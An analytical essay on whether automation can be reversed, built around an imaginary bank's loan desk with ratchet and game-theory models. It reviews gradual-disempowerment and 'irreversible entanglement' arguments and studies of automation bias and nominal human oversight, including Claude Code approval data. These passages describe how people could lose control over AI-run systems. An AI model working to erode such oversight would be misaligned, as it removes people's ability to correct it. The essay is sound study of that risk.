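# Can automation be reversed? How work and decisions pass to machines, and when people take them back

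## What it would mean for automation to be irreversible

Automation means having a machine do a task that a person did before. Dishwashers and programs that grade loan applications are both examples. People have long disagreed about whether such changes can be undone, and computers have intensified the disagreement. Some writers hold that each task handed to computers makes the next handover more likely and harder to reverse, until people no longer make the decisions. Others answer that customers want human contact, that firms undo automation when it fails, and that people stayed in charge through earlier changes of technology.

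Part of the difficulty is that "irreversible" can mean that a machine will never go out of use, that nobody remembers how to do the work without it, or that nobody has the power to overrule it. An imaginary bank can illustrate how much these meanings differ.

### The loan desk

Suppose the bank employs twenty loan officers, who read applications, call employers, talk to applicants and decide who gets the money. The bank first buys software that fills in the forms with incomes and debts from the records, while the officers still make the decisions. A later version also recommends approval or refusal and gives a score. Some years later, the bank lets the software decide ordinary applications on its own and sends the officers only the complaints. The officers then retire or find other jobs, and the bank doesn't replace them, until it has no loan officers left.

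All of this is automation, but only some of it is delegation, which means letting a machine choose what is done as well as carry it out. The program that grants and refuses loans makes such choices, but the form-filling program doesn't. The recommending program is harder to classify, because the officer still signs but may sign whatever the score suggests. Describing her position requires another term, decision authority, which is the practical power to settle a matter and to overrule whoever or whatever proposed the answer. An officer who has two minutes per file and must write a memo each time she departs from the score has little decision authority, even though she signs.

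So one can ask of any machine whether it stays in use, whether people could still do the work, and who has the last word. At the loan desk, the answer to one of these questions does not settle the others:

| Situation at the bank | Is the software in use? | Could people resume the work? | Who has the last word on a loan? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software decides; officers still judge a tenth of the files by hand and can reverse any result | Yes | Yes | The officers |
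| Officers sign every file but have no time to read it | Yes | For now | In practice, the software |
| Officers are gone; the board sets the lending rules and can change supplier | Yes | No | The software, within the board's rules |
| A court bans the software after the officers have left | No | Not well | Managers who cannot judge a loan |

The bank whose board sets the rules is hard to classify. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It adds that control exists at different levels and always belongs to somebody. The board may control how much the bank lends even if nobody at the bank can explain why the software refused a given applicant. The applicant has then lost some control, although the board has not. Chin and colleagues also hold that people can lose control without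 any machine gaining it. The bank under the court's ban is an example, because it no longer uses the software but still cannot do what it wants to do.

Research on automation does not always separate these matters. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) defined "use" as operators voluntarily switching a machine on or off. That definition fits a driver with cruise control better than it fits the loan officer, whose employer decides whether the software runs. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) makes more of the distinctions, with separate variables for what a person can do, how far the person depends on AI, and how much work the person hands over. But it has no variable for authority, and an officer may do nearly all the work herself yet lack the power to overrule a score.

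### A test for a ratchet

A ratchet is a process that moves forward easily but does not move back when the advantage that started it disappears. We can test whether a bank's automation is a ratchet by removing the advantage that made the bank adopt the software and seeing whether people take the work back.

Suppose an expert loan officer's work is worth 1.0 a year to the bank, in some unit, and the software's work is worth 1.2, both after running costs. The bank adopts the software. Then the economy changes, the patterns in the old loan records no longer predict who repays, and the value of the software's work falls to 0.8. If the officers' work is still worth 1.0, the bank goes back to them, and the automation is reversed. But the officers may not have judged a loan in years, and lack of practice may have cut the value of their work to 0.5. In that case the bank keeps the software, even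 though it would not have adopted software worth 0.8 when the officers' work was worth 1.0.

This is called hysteresis. A system's present state depends on its past, so restoring old conditions does not restore the old state. In the example, a bank relies on the software only once it is worth more than 1.0 (its adoption threshold) and gives it up only if its value falls below 0.5 (its return threshold). If the software is worth 0.8, a bank that has already automated will keep using it, while a bank that never automated will still employ officers, even if both face the same market and can buy the same software. Between the two thresholds, a bank's history determines whether it uses officers or software.

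A machine that the bank keeps because it is still better does not pass the test. If the software stays at 1.2 for thirty years, the bank will presumably use it for thirty years. This is no evidence for or against a ratchet, because the bank has had no reason to go back. The officers' skill may have decayed without anyone noticing, since nobody finds out what their work is worth until it is needed.

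The cost of going back can keep the bank using the software even when its officers have kept their skill. If the officers are still at 1.0 and the software at 0.8, going back gains 0.2 a year. But if it also has a one-time cost of 1.0, for recruitment, offices and the penalty in the supplier's contract, the bank needs five years to recover that cost, and it will keep the software if it looks only three years ahead. This is called lock-in, which means staying with an arrangement because leaving costs too much, although another would now be better. It differs from the case where the officers are at 0.5, because there they have become worse than the software. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's argument that institutions grow around their computers until they cannot remove them is largely about lock-in.

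The figure of 0.5 does not have to be permanent either. If two years of practice would bring the officers back to 1.0, the bank loses 0.3 a year while they learn, 0.6 in all, and then needs three years at a gain of 0.2 a year to recover it. Whether the work "comes back" therefore depends on how long people are prepared to wait and who bears the loss in the meantime. The results of formal models of return depend a good deal on whether lost skill can recover. In the model in *The enrichment paradox* (2026), skill that has fallen to zero never regrows, even after people remove the AI completely.

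The test is about work and doesn't show who holds power. A board that keeps the 0.8 software may have considered the alternatives and chosen it, and it remains entitled to choose differently next year. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, state and culture step by step as these stop needing human participation. For that to happen, work must pass to machines without returning, and people must also lose the final say over decisions.

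### Early warnings

The worry that automation can't be undone is older than the computer. In June 1863, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, which described machines as a new kingdom of life that people were breeding, much as natural selection breeds animals. Butler wrote that more people every day spent their lives tending machines. He expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and to live rather comfortably. He proposed destroying every machine at once, and argued that anyone who called this impossible only proved that "the mischief is already done".

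It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant this, but people still make the same inference. It fails because people can govern something they cannot do without, as a city council governs the city's waterworks. Butler showed at most that the machines would stay in use, but he concluded that people had stopped being masters. He also conceded that machines depended on people for repair and reproduction, and his conclusion doesn't account for the power this gives people over them.

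In *The Technological Society* (1954 in French and 1964 in English, according to Crabtree, 2022), the French historian and sociologist Jacques Ellul made the broader claim that technical progress is irreversible. By technique he meant efficient method of every kind, including machines, so his claim concerns a civilisation's whole stock of methods and does not imply that a particular bank will keep a particular program. The ratchet test can hardly be applied to a claim this broad, since nobody has seen the advantage of technique as a whole disappear. *Confronting the Technological Society*, published in The New Atlantis, rejects as unjust the reading that Ellul simply preached doom, and points to a message of freedom in his wider work.

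In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener granted that people can in theory criticise what a machine does. But because machines act quickly and people understand slowly, the criticism may come long after it could be of use. He pointed to checkers programs that learned from their own games and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He also imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

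In Wiener's examples, people cannot undo what the machine has already done. At the loan desk, the software might grant ten thousand bad loans over a weekend. The bank can switch it off on Monday and have officers at the desk on Tuesday, but the money is still gone. Wiener also saw that authority can move without anyone handing it over. He remarked that in ancient times a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a less intelligent Roman master.

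The statement closest to the present dispute became widely known through Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) quoted a long passage he had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The passage was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and, in his view, criminally insane, but admitted that he saw some merit in the reasoning.

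In the passage, people let machines make more of their decisions because the machines' decisions bring better results. This happens without anyone surrendering power or any machine seizing it. Meanwhile, society grows so complex that people can no longer make the necessary decisions intelligently. By then they depend on the machines so heavily that turning the machines off "would amount to suicide", and they have "no practical choice but to accept all of the machines' decisions".

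Kaczynski's argument is better than Butler's because it includes a reason for each stage except the last. People would keep using the machines because they get better results, and could not take the work back because it would be too complex. It doesn't follow that people must accept *every* decision. People who cannot run a power grid by hand might still choose between two programs for running it, or tell the program which districts to supply first. Kaczynski also allowed for another outcome, in which a tiny elite keeps control of the large systems, leaving most people without the final say.

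### The reply: people choose, resist and abandon

In *Don't Count Society Out*, John Seely Brown and Duguid (2001) answered Joy directly by arguing against technological determinism, the belief that technology settles social outcomes and that the future can therefore be predicted from technology alone. Gunpowder, the printing press and the railway changed society, they wrote, but governments, courts, markets and social movements also redirected each of them. Forecasters who look only at the technology miss these social forces and conclude that nothing can slow or stop it.

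The critic Raymond Williams had attacked the same picture. *Let Them Eat Laptops* (2007) quotes his hostile summary of it, in which a new technology "emerges" from study and experiment and then changes the society into which it has emerged. The summary leaves out the people who ordered the technology and paid for it. The manager who chose the software for the loan desk could have chosen a version that left the decision with the officers.

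Brown and Duguid could draw on many failed predictions. In 1940 R. M. Langer, a physicist at Caltech, promised that uranium would power homes within his own time. In 1974 experts expected some 4,000 nuclear plants in the United States by the end of the century, but there were about 100. The internet was supposed to free people from large organisations, yet the number of self-employed Americans outside farming fell between 1994 and 1999, the first five-year fall since 1960.

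These cases show that people don't always adopt a new technology, but they are little evidence about whether people can go back, since a household that never owned a reactor had nothing to return from. Brown and Duguid's account of genetically modified crops is more relevant. The companies met protest and regulation in Europe and India, Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds, and some farmers uprooted crops they had already planted because they feared that buyers would reject them. Those farmers, at least, did reverse course. It was easy compared with the loan desk because they still knew how to grow ordinary plants, so their old method was still worth roughly its full 1.0.

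Many technologies have been abandoned, but each case has to be judged by what came next. Places Journal's *Extinct* includes flying boats, incandescent bulbs and lobotomy instruments. Other electric lamps replaced the incandescent bulb, and people did not go back to candles. Butler expected watches to drive clocks to extinction, and did not find this reassuring for mankind. Lobotomy better supports Brown and Duguid's side, because doctors gave up the practice along with the instruments.

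Part of their reply is now out of date. They took comfort from the limits of machines, which in 2001 could not hold a conversation or learn in any significant way, and they described natural language processing as forever around the next corner. Programs can now hold conversations and learn. Their social argument does not depend on those limits, but it mostly addressed Joy's fear of self-replicating devices, and much less the slow drift described in Kaczynski's passage. Drift is harder to resist than a seed company because there may be no single event for protesters to object to.

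Brown and Duguid's further point, that a sense of inescapable gloom can disarm a society, is stronger than it may seem. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who argue that technology may not drive history, but influential people believe that it does, and their belief has consequences. For example, a bank manager who is sure that loan officers have no future might stop training them while the software still only makes recommendations. Some years later, their work would be worth 0.5, and her forecast would have helped create a ratchet that keeps the bank from going back when the software fails.

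## How competition pushes firms and states to delegate

So far the imaginary bank has chosen its software freely. Suppose now that its managers would rather keep their loan officers, but a rival bank lets software decide ordinary applications. The rival answers in a minute, while the bank takes four days, and because the rival pays fewer salaries, it can lend at a slightly lower rate. Applicants with good records, who can borrow anywhere, go to the rival. The bank is left with the doubtful ones, its profits fall, and its shareholders ask why it pays twenty people to do work that the rival's software does. Eventually a manager buys the software, perhaps without ever having thought it better than the officers.

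This argument holds only if the rival's saving is real, customers can change banks and care more about speed and price than about anything the officers gave them, and the owners are impatient. A savings bank owned by its depositors, in a town with no other lender, could ignore the program for decades.

Where the steps hold, the pressure falls hardest on human review. If a program scores an application in a second, the officer's twenty-minute check makes up nearly all of the remaining time and cost. A manager who wants to match the rival has little else to cut, and cutting the check leaves the program to make the decision as well as do the scoring.

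### From one bank to a whole society

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the fullest version of this argument, which they build on six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures at present serve people tolerably well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems in line partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because the systems need human labour and thought in order to run.
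3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where the systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when a company turns its profits into influence over the law.
6. If all this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may be unable even to keep themselves alive.

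Kulveit and colleagues' argument rests mostly on the influence that people have without trying. They point out that consumer spending makes up around 70% of the American economy and that about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. A bank in such an economy has to please wage earners whether or not it cares about them. They compare this with states that live on oil revenue instead of taxes, where governments depend less on their citizens and so have less need to listen to them. The comparison is suggestive, but oil states still need human soldiers, clerks and police, so it covers only part of what Kulveit and colleagues have in mind.

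They name four incentives that would lead firms to hand work and authority to AI. The first is competitive pressure, as at the loan desk. A company that insists on strict human oversight of its investments or supply chain may lose to one that doesn't. The second is scale, because a company can copy a program for the price of the computing, while each new expert needs years of training. The third is gaps in regulation. An employer owes its staff minimum wages, safe conditions and social security contributions, but owes almost nothing comparable for software. The fourth is that firms and individuals invest less in human ability once they expect a machine to take over the task, as the manager did when she stopped training her loan officers.

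Some of these incentives would last longer than others if the software lost its advantage. A legislature could close the regulatory gap fairly quickly by taxing software as it taxes wages. The difference in scale would be harder to remove, because it makes delegation fast and reversal slow. A bank can add a thousand software reviewers in an afternoon but needs years to train twenty officers. If a generation goes untrained, its skills are lost, and no change in a rival's behaviour will restore them.

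Kulveit and colleagues describe similar motives for states. A country that relies on people for its defence, economic development or regulation may fall behind countries that give AI more power. Software can also process cases continuously and apply a policy consistently, and it doesn't take bribes, build up a following or refuse an order on grounds of conscience, as officials sometimes do. Only the fear of falling behind depends on having a rival, so a government without rivals might still want to replace officials with software that follows orders.

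Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* independently supports the claim about rivalry. It argues that competition among states makes leaders more willing to speed up the adoption of new technology, because they want to avoid attack or coercion by others. But it covers technology in general, and a government can buy a new weapon for fear of its neighbours and still leave the decision to fire with an officer. The argument therefore supports the spread of machines more directly than it supports people's loss of authority over decisions.

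### When machines set the pace

The loan desk lost business because it was slow and expensive. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, adds that delegation by some firms can change the conditions under which everyone else works. It describes a "self-reinforcing dependence" in which companies first use AI for emails and administration, then for whole projects, departments and supply chains. Once AI-run operations set the pace, people need still more AI to keep up. If a bank's suppliers and customers all negotiate through software that replies within seconds, a loan officer who wants to read the contract overnight holds up everyone.

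They call the next stage "irreversible entanglement". By then markets and essential infrastructure depend on AI so heavily that removing it would risk collapse, and people have lost the skills they would need to take over. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with the power grid, which a country could in principle switch off, but only at immense cost. The stage combines two obstacles that were separate in the loan desk example, the cost of leaving and the loss of ability. They conclude from this that effective control also passes to the machines. This inference has the same weakness as Kaczynski's, since people who depend on a system may still be able to give it instructions. Hendrycks and colleagues expect commerce to outpace human understanding, which would make instructions harder to give, but they present this as a forecast and offer no data for it.

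Their military case is more persuasive, because an army that falls behind can lose a war and may get no chance to adjust. They argue that a force without automated defences would be outmatched, so governments would come to rely on such systems through a series of decisions that each seemed sensible. They illustrate this pressure in their own recommendations, which advise states to adopt AI-enabled weapons and integrate AI carefully into military command, despite their account of how states might lose control this way. They list meaningful human control over such command as a problem still to solve.

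### A game with two banks

A simple game can illustrate when competition does harm. Two banks each decide whether to keep human review of loans or automate it. The numbers are invented and represent yearly profit.

| | Rival keeps human review | Rival automates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Bank keeps human review** | 10 each | Bank 6, rival 12 |
| **Bank automates** | Bank 12, rival 6 | 8 each |

If the rival keeps its reviewers, the bank earns 12 by automating and 10 by keeping its own. If the rival automates, the bank earns 8 by automating and 6 by keeping its reviewers. Automating is better in both cases, and the rival faces the same payoffs, so both automate and earn 8 each, less than the 10 each would earn if neither automated. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

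Neither bank has a reason to go back alone, since its profit would drop from 8 to 6. If both went back, each would earn 10 again. But if they only promised to do so, each could earn 12 by breaking the promise, so they would need a rule that binds them both.

If one entry changes, so that the banks earn 13 each when both automate, automating is still the better choice whatever the rival does, and a bank that holds out still falls to 6. The competitive pressure is at least as strong as before, but there is no trap, because both banks prefer the result to the 10 they started with and a joint return would cost each of them 3. Whether competition has done harm therefore depends on what automation yields when everybody has it. Once both banks own the software, the gains cancel if it mainly lets one bank take good customers from the other, but they need not cancel if it does the work at lower cost.

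Profit is also a poor measure of the other things at stake. The fall from 10 to 8 could come from lower interest rates, and borrowers would then benefit from the trap. The banks could also earn 13 each while nobody on their staff can overrule a loan refusal. In the milder of the two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich or become richer, through ownership or state payments, while their influence over the economy shrinks. That loss of influence remains a concern even if competition makes delegation profitable for everyone involved.

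The original game is also not yet a ratchet in the sense of the first section. Both banks stay automated because automating still earns more than holding out, and they would both go back if the software became bad enough to change that. To get a ratchet, suppose that both banks have automated and the software then loses part of its edge, so that a bank automating alone would earn 9 instead of 12, with the other numbers in the table unchanged. Two banks with human reviewers would now have no reason to automate, since each earns 10 and would earn only 9 by automating alone. But two banks that have already automated will keep the software, since the first to go back would earn 6 instead of 8. This happens even though the original advantage of automating has gone, no officer has lost any skill, and neither bank pays anything to switch. This version is easier to escape than the prisoner's dilemma,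 because neither bank has a reason to cheat if it trusts the other to go back, so talking may be enough.

### When laid-off workers stop buying

The two-bank game assumes its payoffs, while *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) derives its own from the fact that workers are also customers. In its model, *N* identical firms sell the same product, and each chooses what share of its tasks to give to AI. Each automated task saves the firm *s*, the wage minus the cost of the AI. Each further task is harder to integrate than the one before, by an amount that depends on a constant *k*. Workers spend part of their income on the product, while the firms' owners spend nothing on it. People who lose their jobs recover some of their income through new work or benefits, and the industry loses what they would have spent from the rest, an amount *ℓ* per automated task.

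The firms sell at the same market price and split the industry's revenue equally. A firm that automates a task therefore keeps the whole saving *s* but bears only *ℓ/N* of the lost spending, and its rivals bear the rest. It automates until the share of automated tasks reaches (*s* − *ℓ/N*)/*k*. If the firms decided together, they would stop at (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. The gap, *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*, grows with the number of firms.

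The following example uses values from one of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustrations and sets the wage at 1. There are seven firms, *k* is 1, and the AI costs 0.3 per task. Workers spend half their income on the product and recover 30% of lost wages. These values make *s* 0.7 and *ℓ* 0.35. Each firm automates 65% of its tasks, although all seven would earn the most if each stopped at 35%. Workers' income falls to 54.5% of its former level, and the firms' gain from automation is under 2% of their original wage bill. If each firm stopped at 35%, workers' income would fall only to 75.5%, and the firms' gain would be about 6%.

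In this example, the firms would gain if they all cut automation to 35%, but they would be slightly worse off if they all cut it to zero. So even in a model where firms automate too much, a full return to human work need not be an improvement.

The harsher result appears when fitting AI into the firm costs nothing (*k* is zero). Each firm then automates everything or nothing. If the AI saves less per task than the lost spending it causes, full automation leaves every firm poorer than it began, as in the two-bank game with 8 in the last cell. If the saving exceeds the lost spending, full automation raises every firm's profit, as in the game with 13 in that cell. In this version, firms therefore lose money only if AI is just a little cheaper than people. Workers lose income in both cases.

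Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also identify when the excess disappears. A monopolist bears all of the lost spending itself, so it doesn't over-automate. Competing firms don't over-automate either if displaced workers recover their full income, and they automate too little if the workers move into better-paid jobs. Falling wages and the free entry of new firms don't remove the excess. AI that produces more per task makes it larger, because each firm hopes to take sales from the others. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that buyers would then also get more goods for their money.

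A lot depends on how much income displaced workers recover. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite mixed historical evidence. People who lost their jobs in the past suffered large and lasting losses, but earlier technological changes often led eventually to better-paid work. The amount of income recovered may therefore differ between the first ten years and the first fifty.

The model also can't show whether firms would reverse their decisions to automate. Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026) observe in *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* that it covers a single period. The firms all choose once, at the same time, with no later period in which they could change their minds. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe automation decisions as substantially irreversible when they explain why firms couldn't enforce an agreement among themselves, but they don't derive this irreversibility from the model.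 The model treats all automated tasks alike, whether or not someone keeps the power to overrule the result.

### What the layoffs show

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas see recent layoffs as a sign that firms are heading this way. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. More than 100,000 technology workers lost their jobs in 2025, and AI was given as a main cause in over half of the cases. Most of the cuts were in customer support, operations and middle management.

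These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because a company that hired too many people has a motive to blame AI, which investors may prefer as an explanation. Dorsey's forecast fits the step in the argument where managers follow one another, but managers could follow one another whether or not the software can do the work. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also cite an estimate that about 80% of American workers have jobs with some tasks that language models could automate. The estimate covers what employers might hand over, and is little evidence of how fast they are doing it.

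Evidence for the trap would have to show that firms automated, did worse as a group, and stayed automated because none of them could afford to go back first. Layoffs alone aren't enough, because they would also happen in the case where everyone earns 13.

### Would people let it happen?

The argument so far has focused on managers, investors and generals, and has included hardly anyone who objects. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes this omission his main complaint against gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues. He argues that they include no feedback that slows the trend, only feedback that strengthens it, and show society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He finds this implausible because earlier technological changes provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers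 attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters used a strike in 2023 to demand rules on AI.

Jedlička expects conflict over AI to open up several possible futures. People who lose work or autonomy may form movements against AI, while those who depend on it for their living may organise to defend it. The United States, the European Union and China have different institutions and already regulate AI differently. Fear of AI's future effects could also change its course before those effects arrive, and Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity".

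He grants that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived and that present protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. He also accepts that the gradual scenario might hold for a long time before a sudden revolt interrupted it.

Kulveit and colleagues do consider some things that could slow the process. They mention strikes and boycotts, and they propose mandatory human oversight and taxes on AI revenue, but they treat these as measures that people might take and that the same incentives would weaken. They ask why people wouldn't notice what was happening and stop it, and answer that each remedy depends on a system that is itself under pressure. Voters might ask the state to protect jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on influencing the state and public opinion. If the state taxes AI and uses the proceeds to support everyone,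 it no longer depends on its citizens, who now rely on it for support. The more a restriction costs firms, the more they gain by evading it. Police and armies equipped with AI might also predict unrest and suppress it before it grew into a revolt.

The reply about revolt works only if the security services have such systems before the unrest comes, and it doesn't explain why a union couldn't win a strike next year. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest for the early stages, when employers and governments still need the people who are protesting. The reply becomes stronger as they need those people less. How much resistance matters depends largely on whether it comes early enough, and neither side can know that.

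Jedlička also argues that differences between countries make a single worldwide slide into disempowerment unlikely. Kulveit and colleagues worry instead that countries that restrain AI will lose ground to those that don't, until the most powerful economies are the ones whose people have the least say.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe addressed this kind of disagreement in 2015. As Kulveit and colleagues summarise his argument, economic and military competition constrains what happens on a large scale, but everyone can still make uncompetitive choices locally and for a time. A bank with loyal customers can keep its loan officers for ten years, but we can infer little from that about banking as a whole over fifty years. Brown and Duguid's examples of people redirecting technology and Kaczynski's picture of drift could therefore both be accurate, because they describe different timescales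 and numbers of people.

Dafoe's argument applies only where those who fall behind lose customers, territory or independence. It also depends on where the advantage comes from. If most of a bank's gain comes from software that fills in the forms, competition will push it to buy that software but gives it no reason to take the decision away from the officers. Some institutions have no such rivals. A court doesn't lose cases to faster courts, and a tax office doesn't lose taxpayers by employing people to read their letters. These institutions may still delegate to save money or to get more obedient staff, as Kulveit and colleagues expect. But one that regrets the change can go back on its own, if it can find the money and the people.

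## How help with a task turns into power over the decision

Lending decisions can pass to the software even when competition gives the bank no reason to hand them over. The steps can be so small that no manager ever has to choose between the loan officers and the software.

### A scale from tool to decision-maker

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) offered a way to describe such steps, dividing what a machine can take over into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A machine can do much of one function and little of another. The bank's first program gathers nearly all the information but does not select a decision. A program that computes a score also analyses the information, and one that recommends a refusal has begun to select the decision.

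For the selection of decisions, they used a ten-level scale that Sheridan had drawn up earlier with William Verplank. The loan desk could be at any of these levels:

| Level | What the software does | At the loan desk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Nothing | Officers judge each application themselves |
| 2–3 | Offers all the options, or a short list | Officers choose among the loans on the screen |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen shows "refuse" and a score |
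| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if a person approves | The refusal goes out when the officer clicks |
| 6 | Carries it out unless a person objects in time | The refusal goes out at five o'clock unless the officer stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then reports | The officer gets a list of the day's refusals |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only if asked | Officers open a file only when an applicant complains |
| 9–10 | Reports only if it is programmed to see a need, or acts without regard to people | Officers may never learn of a refusal, or cannot stop it |

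Doing nothing has opposite effects at levels 5 and 6. If the officer is ill for a day at level 5, no letters go out, but at level 6 all of them do. The software no longer needs her consent, though the bank may regard the change as a small convenience because the scores and the officer are the same. From level 7 on, she can correct a decision only after the software has carried it out, which is easy for a refusal but hard for a loan that the applicant has already spent.

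A level describes how the bank has set up the software, but the officer's actual role can differ. If she clicks "approve" at level 5 without reading, the software makes the decision much as it would at level 7. Her oversight is then nominal, meaning she formally approves decisions but lacks the time, knowledge or power to change them. The human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agree with their colleague Kaber that such models may poorly describe the operators of complex systems. We therefore have to look at what the officer does as well as the software's settings.

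### Approving by habit

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. A large recent experiment relevant to this bias used Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic that can carry out long series of commands on a user's computer. By default, Claude Code originally asked the user's permission before acting, which put it at level 5.

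For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and gave them programming work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The other 910 approved it, but it never ran. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

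Several limitations weaken this result somewhat. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and those who had already answered 50 requests may have been quick to click from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers would have recognised the command as dangerous if asked, so some may have approved it out of ignorance. The company also had an interest in the outcome, because it published the study to explain why it was replacing the requests with an automated check by default.

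Real users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most commands are harmless, so this alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But they reject 39% of its plans. They may examine a plan more closely because it comes once and describes the whole job, while commands come often and look alike. They may also reject a plan just because they prefer another one, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch errors.

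In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind predict that people who supervise chains of AI agents may start approving work out of habit if the agents ask for verification too often, much as people stop responding to alarms that are constant and often false. They recommend that software run routine tasks without interruption and demand a written reason or manual intervention when a case is uncertain or unexpected. The loan officer would then get fewer files and have to think about each one. This requires the software to recognise which cases are uncertain, and the researchers note that current AI models tend to be overconfident when they are wrong.

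Once officers approve recommendations out of habit, managers have a reason to change the settings. A manager who sees that officers approve 97% of recommendations can reasonably ask why the bank pays them to do it, and move the software from level 5 to level 7. Officers can then lose their formal power over loans because they had stopped using it. Many users of Claude Code had made a similar change before Anthropic did. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had at some point switched off the requests for approval or told the program to stop asking about certain commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests off.

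### Seventy-two seconds per file

An officer might sign without reading from lack of time as well as from habit. Suppose the software makes recommendations on 400 applications a day and a single officer must approve them all. If she works eight hours without breaks, she has 72 seconds for each file. A proper check takes twenty minutes, so she could do only 24 a day.

If she skims most of the files and spends the full twenty minutes on each of 20 doubtful ones, those 20 take up 400 of her 480 minutes, leaving less than 13 seconds for each of the other 380. She also has to pick out the doubtful files at that speed, and will probably rely on the software's score to do it. If she must write a memo whenever she departs from the score, each disagreement leaves even less time for the other files.

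To check all 400 files properly, the bank would need 17 officers, and it had only 20 before it bought the software. Hiring them would cancel most of the saving in salaries that made the software attractive. If the bank keeps the saving and still requires a signature on every file, the officer has to sign most of them without reading them.

Human review of code has also become the constraint inside Anthropic as Claude produces more of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Suppose a program once took 80 hours to write and 20 to review. If AI cuts the writing to 8 hours, the job takes 28 hours, and review makes up 71% of it. Any further large saving has to come from shortening the review.

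At a large enough scale, people cannot review every decision. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, and that the company's monitoring software analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. If each reviewer checked 400 decisions a day, checking a billion in a month of 21 working days would take about 119,000 reviewers. Most of those decisions are presumably trivial, but a person or a machine still has to determine which ones are not.

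### Someone to take the blame

A bank whose officer can't review the files may still want her signature, because it needs someone to answer for the loans. Tomašev and colleagues warn against this arrangement, which they call a "moral crumple zone", a term from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, a person in this position absorbs the blame for an outcome she had no meaningful control over.

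When an officer approves the software's recommendations without time to think about them, it becomes less risky for the bank and the supplier to let the software settle more cases. If an applicant complains about an unfair refusal, the bank can point to the officer who approved it, and the supplier can say that its program only recommended it. Laws that require a human signature may even encourage this arrangement if they don't also require that the person have time to think.

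Blame affects the officer's own choices too. Suppose she is 60% sure that a recommendation is wrong. If she follows it and it is wrong, she gets 1 unit of blame, because everyone follows the software. If she overrules it and it was right, she gets 4 units, because she ignored the bank's expensive system. Her expected blame is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 if she follows the recommendation and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 if she overrules it. She therefore follows a recommendation that she believes is probably wrong, and would overrule it only if she were more than 80% sure it was wrong. This can happen even if she doesn't trust the software and has plenty of time.

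Liability can also slow delegation down. An officer who expects to take the blame may refuse to sign files she hasn't read, and a bank that has to pay for every wrong decision has a reason to give her more time. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks" for chains of agents, which are points where an agent must either take responsibility for everything that follows or stop and ask the person for new authority. Which effect is stronger depends on who bears the consequences of errors. Tomašev and colleagues don't measure how common moral crumple zones are.

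### How much people hand over now

Much of the regular data on delegation comes from the *Economic Index*, a series of reports by Anthropic, which sells the AI model Claude. A classifier sorts conversations with Claude into five types. In a "directive" conversation, the user hands over a complete task, such as translating a document. In a "feedback loop", the user has Claude do the task and replies with short corrections, such as a request to make an email more casual. Anthropic counts both as automation. It counts the other three types as augmentation. In these, people work on a task jointly with Claude, check their own work or learn something.

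By the September 2025 report, directive conversations had risen from 27% to 39% of the total, and automation had overtaken augmentation on the Claude website. The trend had reversed by November 2025, when Anthropic found that automation on the website had fallen four percentage points to 45% and augmentation had risen five points to 52%. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that augmentation's share was 53% in February 2026.

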